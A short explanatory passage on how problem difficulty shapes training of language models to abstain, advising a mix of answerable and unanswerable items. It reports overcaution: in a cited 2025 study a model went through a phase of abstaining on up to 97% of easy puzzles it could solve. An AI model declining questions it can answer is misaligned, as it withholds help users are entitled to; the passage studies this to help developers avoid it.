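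The study did not sort its training problems by difficulty, but difficulty would matter because it affects the model's accuracy, and therefore whether answering scores better than abstaining. If the items are all easy or all hard, the model can do well by always answering or always abstaining, so training does little to teach it which ones it can get right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used both easy and hard logic puzzles, but the model still went through a phase of abstaining on up to 97% of the easy ones before its behavior stabilized. A developer who trains abstention on clear cases therefore needs both questions the model can answer and questions it can't, and should test the model on borderline ones.
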